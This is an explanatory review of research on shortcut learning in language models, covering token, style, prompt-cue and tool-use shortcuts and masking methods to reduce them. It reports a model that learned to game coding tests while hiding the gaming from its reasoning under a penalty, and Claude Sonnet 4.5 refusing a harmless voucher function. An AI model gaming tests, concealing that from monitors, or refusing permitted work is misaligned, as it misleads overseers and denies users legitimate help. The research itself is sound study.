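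The developers of those models keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't confirm which correlations caused the errors. Murray and colleagues could trace the causes only in Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published all the training data.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted shortcuts in text into three types, based on the occurrence of particular words, writing style, and the concepts discussed. Newer work adds sentence structure and cues in the prompt about how to answer.

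### Single words

Fine-tuning can teach a classifier to base its predictions on a single irrelevant word. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class, then fine-tuned models with LoRA, an efficient method that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* setting determines the addition's size.

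One such model was tested on 25,000 texts that all contained a date. The base model put 14,003 of them in class 0 and the rest in class 1. After training on data in which dates marked class 0, the model put 24,686 in class 0. When dates marked class 1 in training instead, it put 24,488 in class 1. Country names and HTML tags had similar effects.

A higher rank increased the model's reliance on a single inserted token, but generally reduced its reliance on inserted tokens when they made up 10% of each affected text. Cleaning the data by having language models paraphrase the texts helped only partly. It removed stray markup but tended to keep dates and country names, which look like part of the content.

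Zhou and colleagues had already found this kind of reliance in older models. They added "honestly" to reviews, more often to those with higher ratings, and reversed the pattern in a second test set. BERT's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each class, fell from 0.625 to 0.314 on business reviews.

### Style and format

Tülu 3 sometimes answers a question about language with code if the question uses formal vocabulary. To trace the cause, Murray and colleagues collected the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that best matched this fault and counted the features that the corresponding prompts shared. Formal, elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

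LaTeX, the markup used for mathematical formulas, had a similar effect. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of replies use a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it generates made-up output for the library. Adding LaTeX to maths questions without changing their content increased Tülu 3's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy.

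A question's format can also change how much a model reasons. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, which ask for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70% shorter on average, often a single word, and its performance dropped by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, showed only minor changes on the same questions, which suggests that Tülu 3's training data caused the effect.

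A low benchmark score may therefore reflect the format of the test's questions rather than a lack of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Topics and concepts

Some shortcuts depend on what a text is about. Of the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, only 220 train it to say that Ai2 created it, yet it sometimes generates the same claim about other companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for a programming function that handles vouchers, citing the risk of payment manipulation. Financial vocabulary is harder to deal with than an irrelevant date because it can help indicate whether a request is harmful, but only in context.

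In the most controlled experiment on concepts as shortcuts, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict a reviewer's rating of how a beer felt in the mouth. They added a separate comment on the beer's smell to each review, and in training the ratings for smell and feel always matched. When the two ratings conflicted in the test, Llama 3 8B's macro F1 fell from 0.667 to 0.441, while the older Llama 2 7B's fell only from 0.797 to 0.772.

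### Sentence structure

A model can also associate a grammatical pattern with a kind of answer. Tülu 3's training data contain about 250 replies that reject a question's false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises too when the question had the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues tested whether these training examples caused the error by retraining models on altered data. Removing the false-premise questions reduced the error, and so did adding questions with true premises and correct answers.

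Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence structure with a dataset of 21,606 examples. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's author, always appeared in its own sequence of parts of speech. After fine-tuning on these sentences, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 completed 94% of the facts correctly in their training pattern, but only 40% when the same facts appeared in a pattern from another kind of fact.

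When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites, which should have changed the answer, the model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time. When they inserted random words with the right parts of speech, it did so only 13% of the time, so sentence structure was not enough on its own. Their best-known example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of these results.

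Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages with 69% accuracy when the patterns were familiar and 36% when they were unfamiliar. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included this dataset. Another reason for caution is that they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so any model sensitive to wording, for whatever reason, would tend to show a gap.

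### Cues in the prompt

Cues about which answer to give are another kind of shortcut. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, list "agree with the user" and "prefer option A" among the rules that lower a model's training loss but cause errors when the model is used. The cue can also be an authority's opinion. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses prompts that begin by stating what a Stanford professor thinks the answer is. The professor is always right, so a model can answer correctly without working on the problem.

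Irrelevant facts in a problem can mislead models too. In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five open models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They added an irrelevant condition to each problem in five maths benchmarks, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 66.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and from 60.0% to 46.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The models tended to use the extra condition in their solutions, or to express doubt about sound steps and abandon them.

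Fu and colleagues infer from these errors that the models rely on spurious correlations, but they did not trace the errors to a correlation in the training data. One plausible candidate is that exercises written for students rarely include unnecessary numbers, so using every number in the problem would usually work. The models may also just be bad at ignoring distractions.

### Preference training

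In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between answers. People, or another model, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Many developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r, by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the chosen answer and y₋ the rejected one. The loss falls when the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that measures only length can then lower the average loss from 0.69, the result of guessing, to 0.50. An assistant trained to get high scores from this reward model will write longer answers, whether or not they are better. The same can happen with neat formatting or agreement with the user.

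A causal approach to reward models estimates how an answer's score would change if its length changed but its quality stayed the same. Ordinary comparisons cannot isolate this effect when length and quality usually vary together, so the approach requires pairs of answers that differ in only one of them.

Some methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on individual answers marked as good or bad. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared both with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In either 10% or 90% of the training examples, the good answers had an irrelevant feature, such as a date, or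 came from an unnaturally narrow range.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected.

| What the good answers had in common | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: a common word such as "the" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: a result between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
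| Questions on a document: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document: located late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are stronger on maths and supervised fine-tuning is stronger on questions about a document. The accuracy levels mostly support this, but supervised fine-tuning also had the two largest drops, both on document questions, so it was not the more robust method there.

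The amount of training may explain part of the difference. The supervised models went through the data three times, while the others went through it once. The supervised models' learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also four to seven times higher. The experiment also can't show whether the models adopted the irrelevant features, because it measured only whether answers were correct. A model that added a date to every answer could still get full marks.

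### Agents that call tools for the wrong reason

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. Developers use this method to train *agents*, models that use tools such as a search engine. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a useless search does not lower the reward.

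Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, showed that agents can learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant cue. They define this with two conditions. The first is

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)

where π is the probability that the agent uses tool T, x is the question and a is the cue. The second is that using T gives no better chance of a reward on that question than not using it.

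They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In each training run, they attached one cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The cues were a label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affected whether a search was necessary. They then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems. The table gives the search rate in percent.

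| Cue | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 1.7 → 23.4 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
| Web-index label | 2.7 → 22.6 | 0.9 → 40.1 |
| "Reference" | 1.8 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 21.3 |

For agents trained without any cue, adding one at test time raised the rate by at most 1.8 points. The useless searches did not always harm the answers. With the web-index label, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the problem. With the answer tags, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 93.4% without them.

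The reverse experiment had a different result. Yang and colleagues attached cues associated with programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the maths problems, then tested whether the cues made the agent run Python on factual questions. The cues did not clearly increase Python use compared with agents trained without them. The researchers attribute the difference to *task competence*. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the agent already does successfully, so an agent that has not learned to use Python well has no successful habit for the cue to trigger.

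Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to separate the effect of the agent's competence with a tool from the effect of the cue's meaning. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Search cues attached to maths problems did not make the agent run Python on factual questions to any meaningful extent. They conclude that a strong shortcut requires both a well-learned tool and a cue whose meaning fits that tool.

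Both parts of this conclusion have limited support. The study included only one well-learned task and one poorly learned one, so some other difference between factual questions and maths could be responsible. The answer tags have little to do with searching, yet they produced the largest effect on DeepMath. Yang and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with a single model.

They also varied the strength of the correlation, using the answer tags. When all the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. When 90% or 80% were factual, the increase was about 12 points, and at 70% it was zero. The exact threshold is uncertain because each setting was run only once, but the result suggests that some correlation can remain without causing harm.

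Their remedy is to reward the decision to use a tool as well as the final answer. Another language model judges whether each call was necessary, and the agent receives

reward = r − 0.5 × u

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and u is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer with two useless searches earns nothing. With this reward, the search rate on maths problems was at most 0.3%, with or without the cue, and accuracy was about as high as for agents trained without cues. The reported results cover only maths problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well. The judge also needs no information about the cue, unlike a mask, but it does need to know when a tool is necessary.

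Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a shortcut to the answer itself. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* describes a dataset of difficult maths questions in which each question's index number is its answer. A small model learned to exploit this pattern when trained on the dataset with reinforcement learning.

### Do larger models rely on shortcuts less?

The evidence is mixed, sometimes within a single study. The table shows by how many points a shortcut changed each model's score. Each row compares two models from the same family. The studies use different kinds of scores, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

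| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted tokens, LoRA rank 1 (Mateos Salles and colleagues) | OpenELM 270M: 18.5 | OpenELM 3B: 8.6 |
| Inserted tokens, LoRA rank 16 | OpenELM 270M: 1.9 | OpenELM 3B: 2.0 |
| Sentence pattern of another kind of fact (Shaib and colleagues) | OLMo-2 1B: 51 | OLMo-2 13B: 54 |
| "No answer", supervised (Shuieh and colleagues) | Llama 3B: 32.0 | Llama 70B: 40.2 |
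| "No answer", KTO | Llama 3B: 6.3 | Llama 70B: 2.9 |
| "Honestly" in business reviews (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) | Llama 2 7B: 4.2 | Llama 2 13B: 56.2 |
| "Honestly" in texts expressing emotions (2024) | Llama 2 7B: 32.0 | Llama 2 13B: 11.0 |

The evidence that larger models depend less on shortcuts looks strongest in the tests that inserted tokens into film reviews. These tests measured how much accuracy a model gained when the tokens were present. At rank 1, the gain fell from 20.1 points for a model with 22 million parameters to less than one point for Llama 3 with 8 billion. However, a model that already classifies 97% of ordinary reviews correctly can gain no more than three points, even if it depends heavily on the tokens. The same limit means that the main counterexample, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that gained 12.3 points, classified at most 88% of ordinary reviews correctly,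 so it may not have learned the task well.

Other comparisons involve models that differ in more than size. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen, lost 11.9% of its accuracy when given irrelevant conditions, while the 8-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, lost 23.1%. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, did much better in the search for wrong contradictions (9% compared with 52%) but worse in the search for replies that ignore a user's distress or other needs (39% compared with 12%).

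*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that stronger spurious correlations in the training data made small language models worse at recalling facts about people they had learned about, and less likely to decline questions about people they had not. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce these effects.

Greater capability may even help a model learn subtler shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is why Llama 3 8B, despite its better pretraining, was more affected than Llama 2 7B by an author's style and by opinions on a beer's smell. A model must recognise Hemingway's style before it can use it to predict a rating.

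Models pretrained broadly on both images and text also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 spurious patterns, and even the best model often relied on the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models more robust to patterns that were not in those examples, but it lowered their overall performance.

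## What happened when masks were applied to words?

Masks can make a language model rely less on a known word, but researchers have shown this mainly in small models such as BERT. Ghitu and colleagues adapted their image methods to text in 2025 and tested them on film reviews. Other token-level methods differ in where the mask comes from and in how training uses it.

### From pixels to tokens

For text, the mask has one entry per token, with a 1 for each token that is irrelevant to the label. A pixel is a number that can rise or fall slightly, but a token is not, so the software computes the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. In BERT, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. Ghitu and colleagues' text version of the gradient penalty amounts to

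loss = ℓ + λ · Σₜ mₜ · ‖∂ℓ/∂eₜ‖

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, eₜ is the embedding of token t, mₜ is its mask entry and λ sets the penalty's weight.

This formula penalises the gradient of the loss, whereas Ross and colleagues' penalty for images used F, the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. The choice matters when the model is confident. With two classes, let p be the probability of the correct class and z the correct class's score minus the other's. Then

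∂ℓ/∂e = −(1 − p) · ∂z/∂e
∂F/∂e = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂e

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, ∂ℓ/∂e is only a thousandth of ∂z/∂e, while ∂F/∂e is almost as large as ∂z/∂e. The text formula therefore barely penalizes a model that is confident because of the shortcut.

R4 penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of the input. Text has no obvious neighbourhood, because moving an embedding slightly produces a vector that belongs to no word, whereas darkening a pixel slightly still produces a valid image. Ghitu and colleagues replace whole words instead, using a list of known spurious words.

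Rand-R4 replaces a set percentage of the tokens that are on the list with other words chosen at random from it. It repeats this several times and penalises the largest gradients it finds. Adv-R4 goes through the spurious tokens in order, trying every word on the list at each position and keeping the one that gives the largest gradient. The search draws on an attack called GCG, which finds strings of tokens that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Adv-R4 never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss the worst combination, and the computation it needs grows with the length of the list.

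These swaps can expose a reliance that the ordinary penalty misses. Suppose a model has learned that "spielberg" means a positive review and "jonah" a negative one. On a positive review containing "spielberg", the model is confident and correct, so the gradient of the loss is tiny. When "jonah" replaces "spielberg", the label is still positive but the model is confidently wrong, and the factor 1 − p rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The model can then lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the word or by classifying the review correctly despite it. In the second case, R4 works much like ordinary training on altered reviews.

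However, the swaps weaken the guarantee that R4 offered for images. That guarantee requires the masked gradient to be small all along the line between two inputs, but for text, training checks the gradient only at the embeddings of listed words. A model's output could therefore be flat around both "spielberg" and "jonah" but differ between the two words, the same weakness the original gradient penalty had.

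### Two planted words in film reviews

Ghitu and colleagues tested these methods on *Decoy IMDB*, a dataset they built from 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing. The task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position in each test review. They also used an existing automatic method to extract other spurious words from the reviews.

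The model was a pretrained BERT with a small classifier on top. The table gives accuracy in percent, with reported standard deviations. The smoothed penalty averages the gradients over several versions of the review, in which random tokens anywhere in the text are replaced with random words from the whole vocabulary.

| Training method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
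| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The plain model seems to have relied only on the planted words. It scored 50% on average and near zero on its worst group, as a model would if it were right whenever the word matched the label and wrong whenever it did not. Adv-R4 removed most of this reliance. Its lead over Rand-R4 fits the account above, since Adv-R4 searches for the misleading word while Rand-R4 finds it by chance, but no experiment has tested this.

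The worst-group figures are probably too favourable. Within a run, the worst group can't score higher than the average of all the groups. If its accuracy varied by 25 points between runs while the average hardly moved, it would have to fall far below the average in some runs, lowering its mean. For the smoothed penalty, the mean is only five points below the average, and a gap that small would take at least 17 runs to produce with that much variation. Ghitu and colleagues may instead have averaged each group's accuracy over the runs before picking the lowest. If two groups scored 95% and 45% in one run, and 45% and 95% in the next, this method would give 70%, although the worst group scored 45% both times.

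Neither IBP-Ex nor Cert-R4 has results on text, although Cert-R4 was the best method on three of the four image datasets Ghitu and colleagues tested it on. Both methods depend on interval bounds, which are too loose for a network as deep as BERT, so the text results include no certified limit on how much the planted words can affect a prediction.

The comparison also omits a much simpler remedy. Anyone who knows the two shortcut words can remove the correlation by deleting them from the training reviews or swapping them at random. Without that baseline, the experiment can't show that a gradient penalty is worth its extra computation when the spurious words are known.

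### Training on the words people consider relevant

Annotators can mark the relevant words instead of the irrelevant ones. Researchers call the marked words a *rationale*, and it is roughly a mask with the ones and zeros exchanged. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared methods that train a model to agree with human rationales. All of them minimise

loss = ℓ + λ · Φ(r̂, r)

where r is the human rationale, r̂ gives the importance of each token to the model on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ measures the disagreement between them. One choice for Φ is the mean absolute difference. Take the phrase "a wonderful Spielberg film", in which a person marks only "wonderful", so r = (0, 1, 0, 0). If the model's scores are (0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2), the disagreement is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.45. Training lowers it by giving "wonderful" more importance and "Spielberg" less. This goes further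 than Ross and colleagues' penalty, which leaves the relevant features alone.

Joshi and colleagues used three measures of importance. One multiplies each embedding by its gradient. Another uses the model's *attention weights*, which control how much each token's vector contributes to the others. In the third, the model learns to produce the scores itself. The researchers combined each measure with six versions of Φ and trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can process long texts, three times per combination.

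The sentiment task used short film reviews for training and Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews, and long film reviews for testing. Another task was *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It used the e-SNLI dataset for training and MNLI for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent for the reviews and macro F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for MNLI.

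| Importance measure and Φ | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute difference | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
| Learned scores, absolute difference | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 44.2 |
| Gradient, ranking only | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |

The ranking version requires only that marked words get higher scores than unmarked ones. It was the best choice on MNLI but worse than plain training on all three kinds of review, so a developer could not have known in advance which version to use. No method was significantly better than plain training on new examples from the training datasets, and the gains appeared only in out-of-distribution tests.

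Some of those gains are uncertain. With plain training, accuracy on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs, more than the six-point improvement. The experiment also had no planted shortcut, so better accuracy on Yelp doesn't show which features lost influence.

*Contrast sets* are a more direct test. People create them by editing an example slightly so that its meaning changes, such as turning a favourable review into an unfavourable one. Joshi and colleagues counted how often a model was right about the original and all its edited versions. On film reviews, the rate rose from 73.9% with plain training to 81.5% with the gradient measure and the absolute difference. On an inference dataset, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%.

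Marking every example by hand is slow, so the study also tested automatically marking every word that appears in a general dictionary of emotional words. With the gradient measure and the absolute difference, this worked about as well as human annotation on the long film reviews, at 95.8% compared with 95.5%. The dictionary did less well on artificial sentences written to test specific skills. Only one of the combinations tested with it failed less often than plain training, and sentences involving named entities were a particular weakness.

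### Comparing predictions with and without suspect words

Someone still has to supply the rationale or the dictionary. *Divergence-based regularisation*, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose in *DBR*, gets its masks from a model instead:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the usual way and score each token's contribution to the correct label with *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one.
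2. Treat the three highest-scoring tokens in each example as the suspected shortcut.
3. Train a small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone. The more confident this network is about an example, the more likely the next step is to hide them.
4. Train a second BERT to classify the examples correctly and to give similar probabilities with and without the hidden tokens.

The loss in the last step is

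loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · JSD(p, p′)

where p and p′ are the model's predicted probabilities for the original and the partly hidden text. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is about 0.10.

This loss compares outputs, so it should be grouped with Heo and colleagues' robustness-based training rather than with the gradient penalty. It penalizes a model that gives different answers to different versions of the text, even if small changes to each version barely affect its output.

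Li and colleagues tested the method on inference, checking claims against evidence (the FEVER dataset), and recognising whether two questions mean the same thing (the QQP dataset). Each task has at least one test set designed to defeat a known shortcut. HANS, for instance, contains sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. PAWS contains similarly misleading pairs of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

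| Test set | Plain BERT | Always hide the tokens | Hide them according to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER, symmetric version 1 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER, symmetric version 2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| QQP, ordinary | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

The method improved every out-of-distribution score while barely lowering scores on ordinary data, but its 41.8% accuracy on PAWS is still worse than random guessing. An older method, which gives less weight to examples that a biased model finds easy, reached 57.4% on PAWS, though its accuracy on ordinary question pairs was only 85.2%. PAWS is hard for any token mask because word overlap is a relation between two texts, not a property of any single token.

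Hiding the most influential tokens can also remove real evidence, such as "excellent" in a favourable film review, an example given by Li and colleagues. In the inference data, the suspected words most strongly tied to contradiction were "not", "no" and "never", which sometimes do make one sentence contradict another.

The small network is supposed to identify the examples in which the tokens are a shortcut. Li and colleagues cite its 97% accuracy on inference as evidence that a few words are enough to predict the label. That figure is higher than BERT's accuracy on new examples, but there is reason to doubt it because the three tokens were chosen with the help of the correct label, and the test examples came from the training set that the first BERT had already learned from. The small network's high confidence may therefore partly reflect this leaked information rather than a shortcut.

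Human reading behaviour can help distinguish shortcuts from real evidence. Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, calculate how strongly each word is associated with a label, once using the model's attention and once using a simulation of how long people look at each word. They call the scores Iₙ and Iₕ and rank the words by

shortcut degree = (Iₙ − Iₕ) / Iₙ

A word that scores 0.8 for the model and 0.2 for readers has a shortcut degree of 0.75. Ren and Xiong report that BERT and RoBERTa improved on both ordinary and out-of-distribution data. Still, looking time is an imperfect guide to relevance, since readers often skip short words such as "not".

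### When there is more than one shortcut

Masking one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Section 2's linear model, in which each input gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its noise variance, shows how. Suppose the core feature has a variance of 1, shortcut A has 0.25 and shortcut B has 0.5. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are

core: 1/7 = 0.14, A: 4/7 = 0.57, B: 2/7 = 0.29

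If a mask removes A entirely, the other two become

core: 1/3 = 0.33, B: 2/3 = 0.67

The core feature gains weight, but B's weight also more than doubles. On examples where B points to the wrong label, the model trained with the mask may do worse than the one trained without it.

Zhiheng Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023 with artificial pictures of cars, and called it a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma". In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined it with photographs in which the background, an added watermark, or both indicated the label. A vision transformer did worst on out-of-distribution pictures when trained with informative backgrounds, better with informative watermarks, and in between with both. They conclude that removing a weak shortcut without knowing about a strong one can leave the model relying more heavily on the strong one.

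The method does not require anyone to identify the shortcuts. It first trains a model with an additional loss that discourages confident mistakes. A second model of the same design then learns from the first model's probabilities, with a random 10% to 20% of its attention positions masked so that it can't always concentrate on the same part of the input. The second model also learns to match the first model's attention over the remaining positions.

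This raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.7% on photographs with both misleading backgrounds and watermarks. The text results, which used BERT, are harder to interpret. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on question pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on pairs with the same meaning, so part of the change came from BERT answering "different" more often.

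HANS and PAWS also test forms of the same shortcut, word overlap, so the evidence that the method can handle several unrelated shortcuts at once comes only from images. This is a serious gap for language models, because ordinary text contains many correlations that nobody planted. The Decoy IMDB test shows what happened to "spielberg" and "jonah", but not whether BERT shifted some of its reliance to other directors' names.

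### Explanations written in words

Explanations can also be written as sentences. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, to write a short reason before each answer. For example, for the claim that a crack sets the Liberty Bell apart from other famous bells, the training text first states that the bell is famous for its large crack, then gives the answer "True".

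The experiments used four tasks: checking factual claims, inference, choosing the more sensible of two sentences, and detecting offensive posts. Each task had 1,000 training examples, selected so that an irrelevant cue always matched the label. The four cues were a long text, a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a cluster of texts with similar embeddings. In the 500 test examples, the cues kept their natural distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent. Results that involve a cue are averaged over the cues.

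| Task | No cue, answers only | No cue, with reasons | Cue, answers only | Cue, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Inference | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| More sensible sentence | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Offensive posts | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Writing reasons helped most where the cue had done the most damage, but it usually lowered accuracy slightly when there was no cue. Nobody had to identify the shortcut or mark any words, and the method worked even against the embedding clusters, which people would struggle to notice. In inference, the cluster cue lowered the answers-only model's accuracy by 21 points and did not affect the model that wrote reasons.

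Training models to write reasons did not always work. When long posts were always offensive in training, accuracy on offensive posts was 50.4% without reasons and 53.4% with them. The correlation between predictions and post length fell only from 0.77 to 0.67, so the model that wrote reasons still relied mostly on length. Ludan and colleagues found larger benefits in larger models, while small models could lose accuracy overall, possibly because their explanations were poor. Explanations generated by a model also worked well as training material.

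They trained the model to imitate good reasons. Penalising bad ones is riskier, as Google discovered by accident with its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. A "shortcut" here is a way of gaming the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, rather than a misleading feature of the input.

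Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of gaming in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of gamed solutions that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

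If the signs of gaming track actual gaming, there were 126 gamed solutions at the end for every 100 at the start. Those that the reasoning mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46, so the penalty changed the wording of the reasoning far more than the behaviour.

A gradient penalty can fail in a similar way, because it also acts on an explanation of the model's behaviour. Training can shrink the gradient at each example while the output still depends on the shortcut, or, with the text formula above, simply make the model more confident. But a gradient is a mathematical property of the model's function, so if it is small at every point between two inputs, their outputs must be close. Written reasoning has no comparable link to the answer, since a model can leave out a sentence and still produce the same result. Divergence-based regularisation avoids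 this particular problem by comparing predictions, which penalises the change in the answer itself.

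## Why can a spurious meaning not simply be masked?

Masking suits a shortcut that occupies its own part of the input and never affects the correct answer. The grey square in the digit pictures and "spielberg" at the start of a film review meet both conditions, but many shortcuts in text do not. For example, a biography conveys a person's gender partly through words that also describe the person's work. A word such as "not" often helps determine the correct answer, even in tasks where models rely on it too much.

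### The same words carry the shortcut and the evidence

Here is an invented biography, without its job title, from which a model should predict "nurse":

> She trained as a midwife, spent six years on a maternity ward and now runs a breastfeeding clinic. She lives in Leeds with her husband.

An annotator who wants to hide the gender could try three masks, each larger than the last.

| Masked words | Remaining signs of gender | Remaining signs of the occupation |
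|---|---|---|
| "She", "her" | husband, midwife, maternity, breastfeeding | midwife, maternity ward, breastfeeding clinic |
| Also "husband" | midwife, maternity, breastfeeding | midwife, maternity ward, breastfeeding clinic |
| Also "midwife", "maternity", "breastfeeding" | almost none | ward, clinic |

The gender is still easy to guess with either of the two smaller masks, while the largest mask leaves text that fits a doctor as well as a nurse.

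More careful marking would not help, because the mask has only one entry per token. Suppose that "midwife" occurs in 8% of female nurses' biographies, 1% of male nurses' and 0.2% of doctors', and that 90% of nurses are women. The word is then about 36 times as common among nurses as among doctors, and eight times as common among female nurses as among male ones. Setting the word's entry to 1 so that the model ignores its association with gender would also make the model ignore its association with occupation, while a 0 would let it use both.

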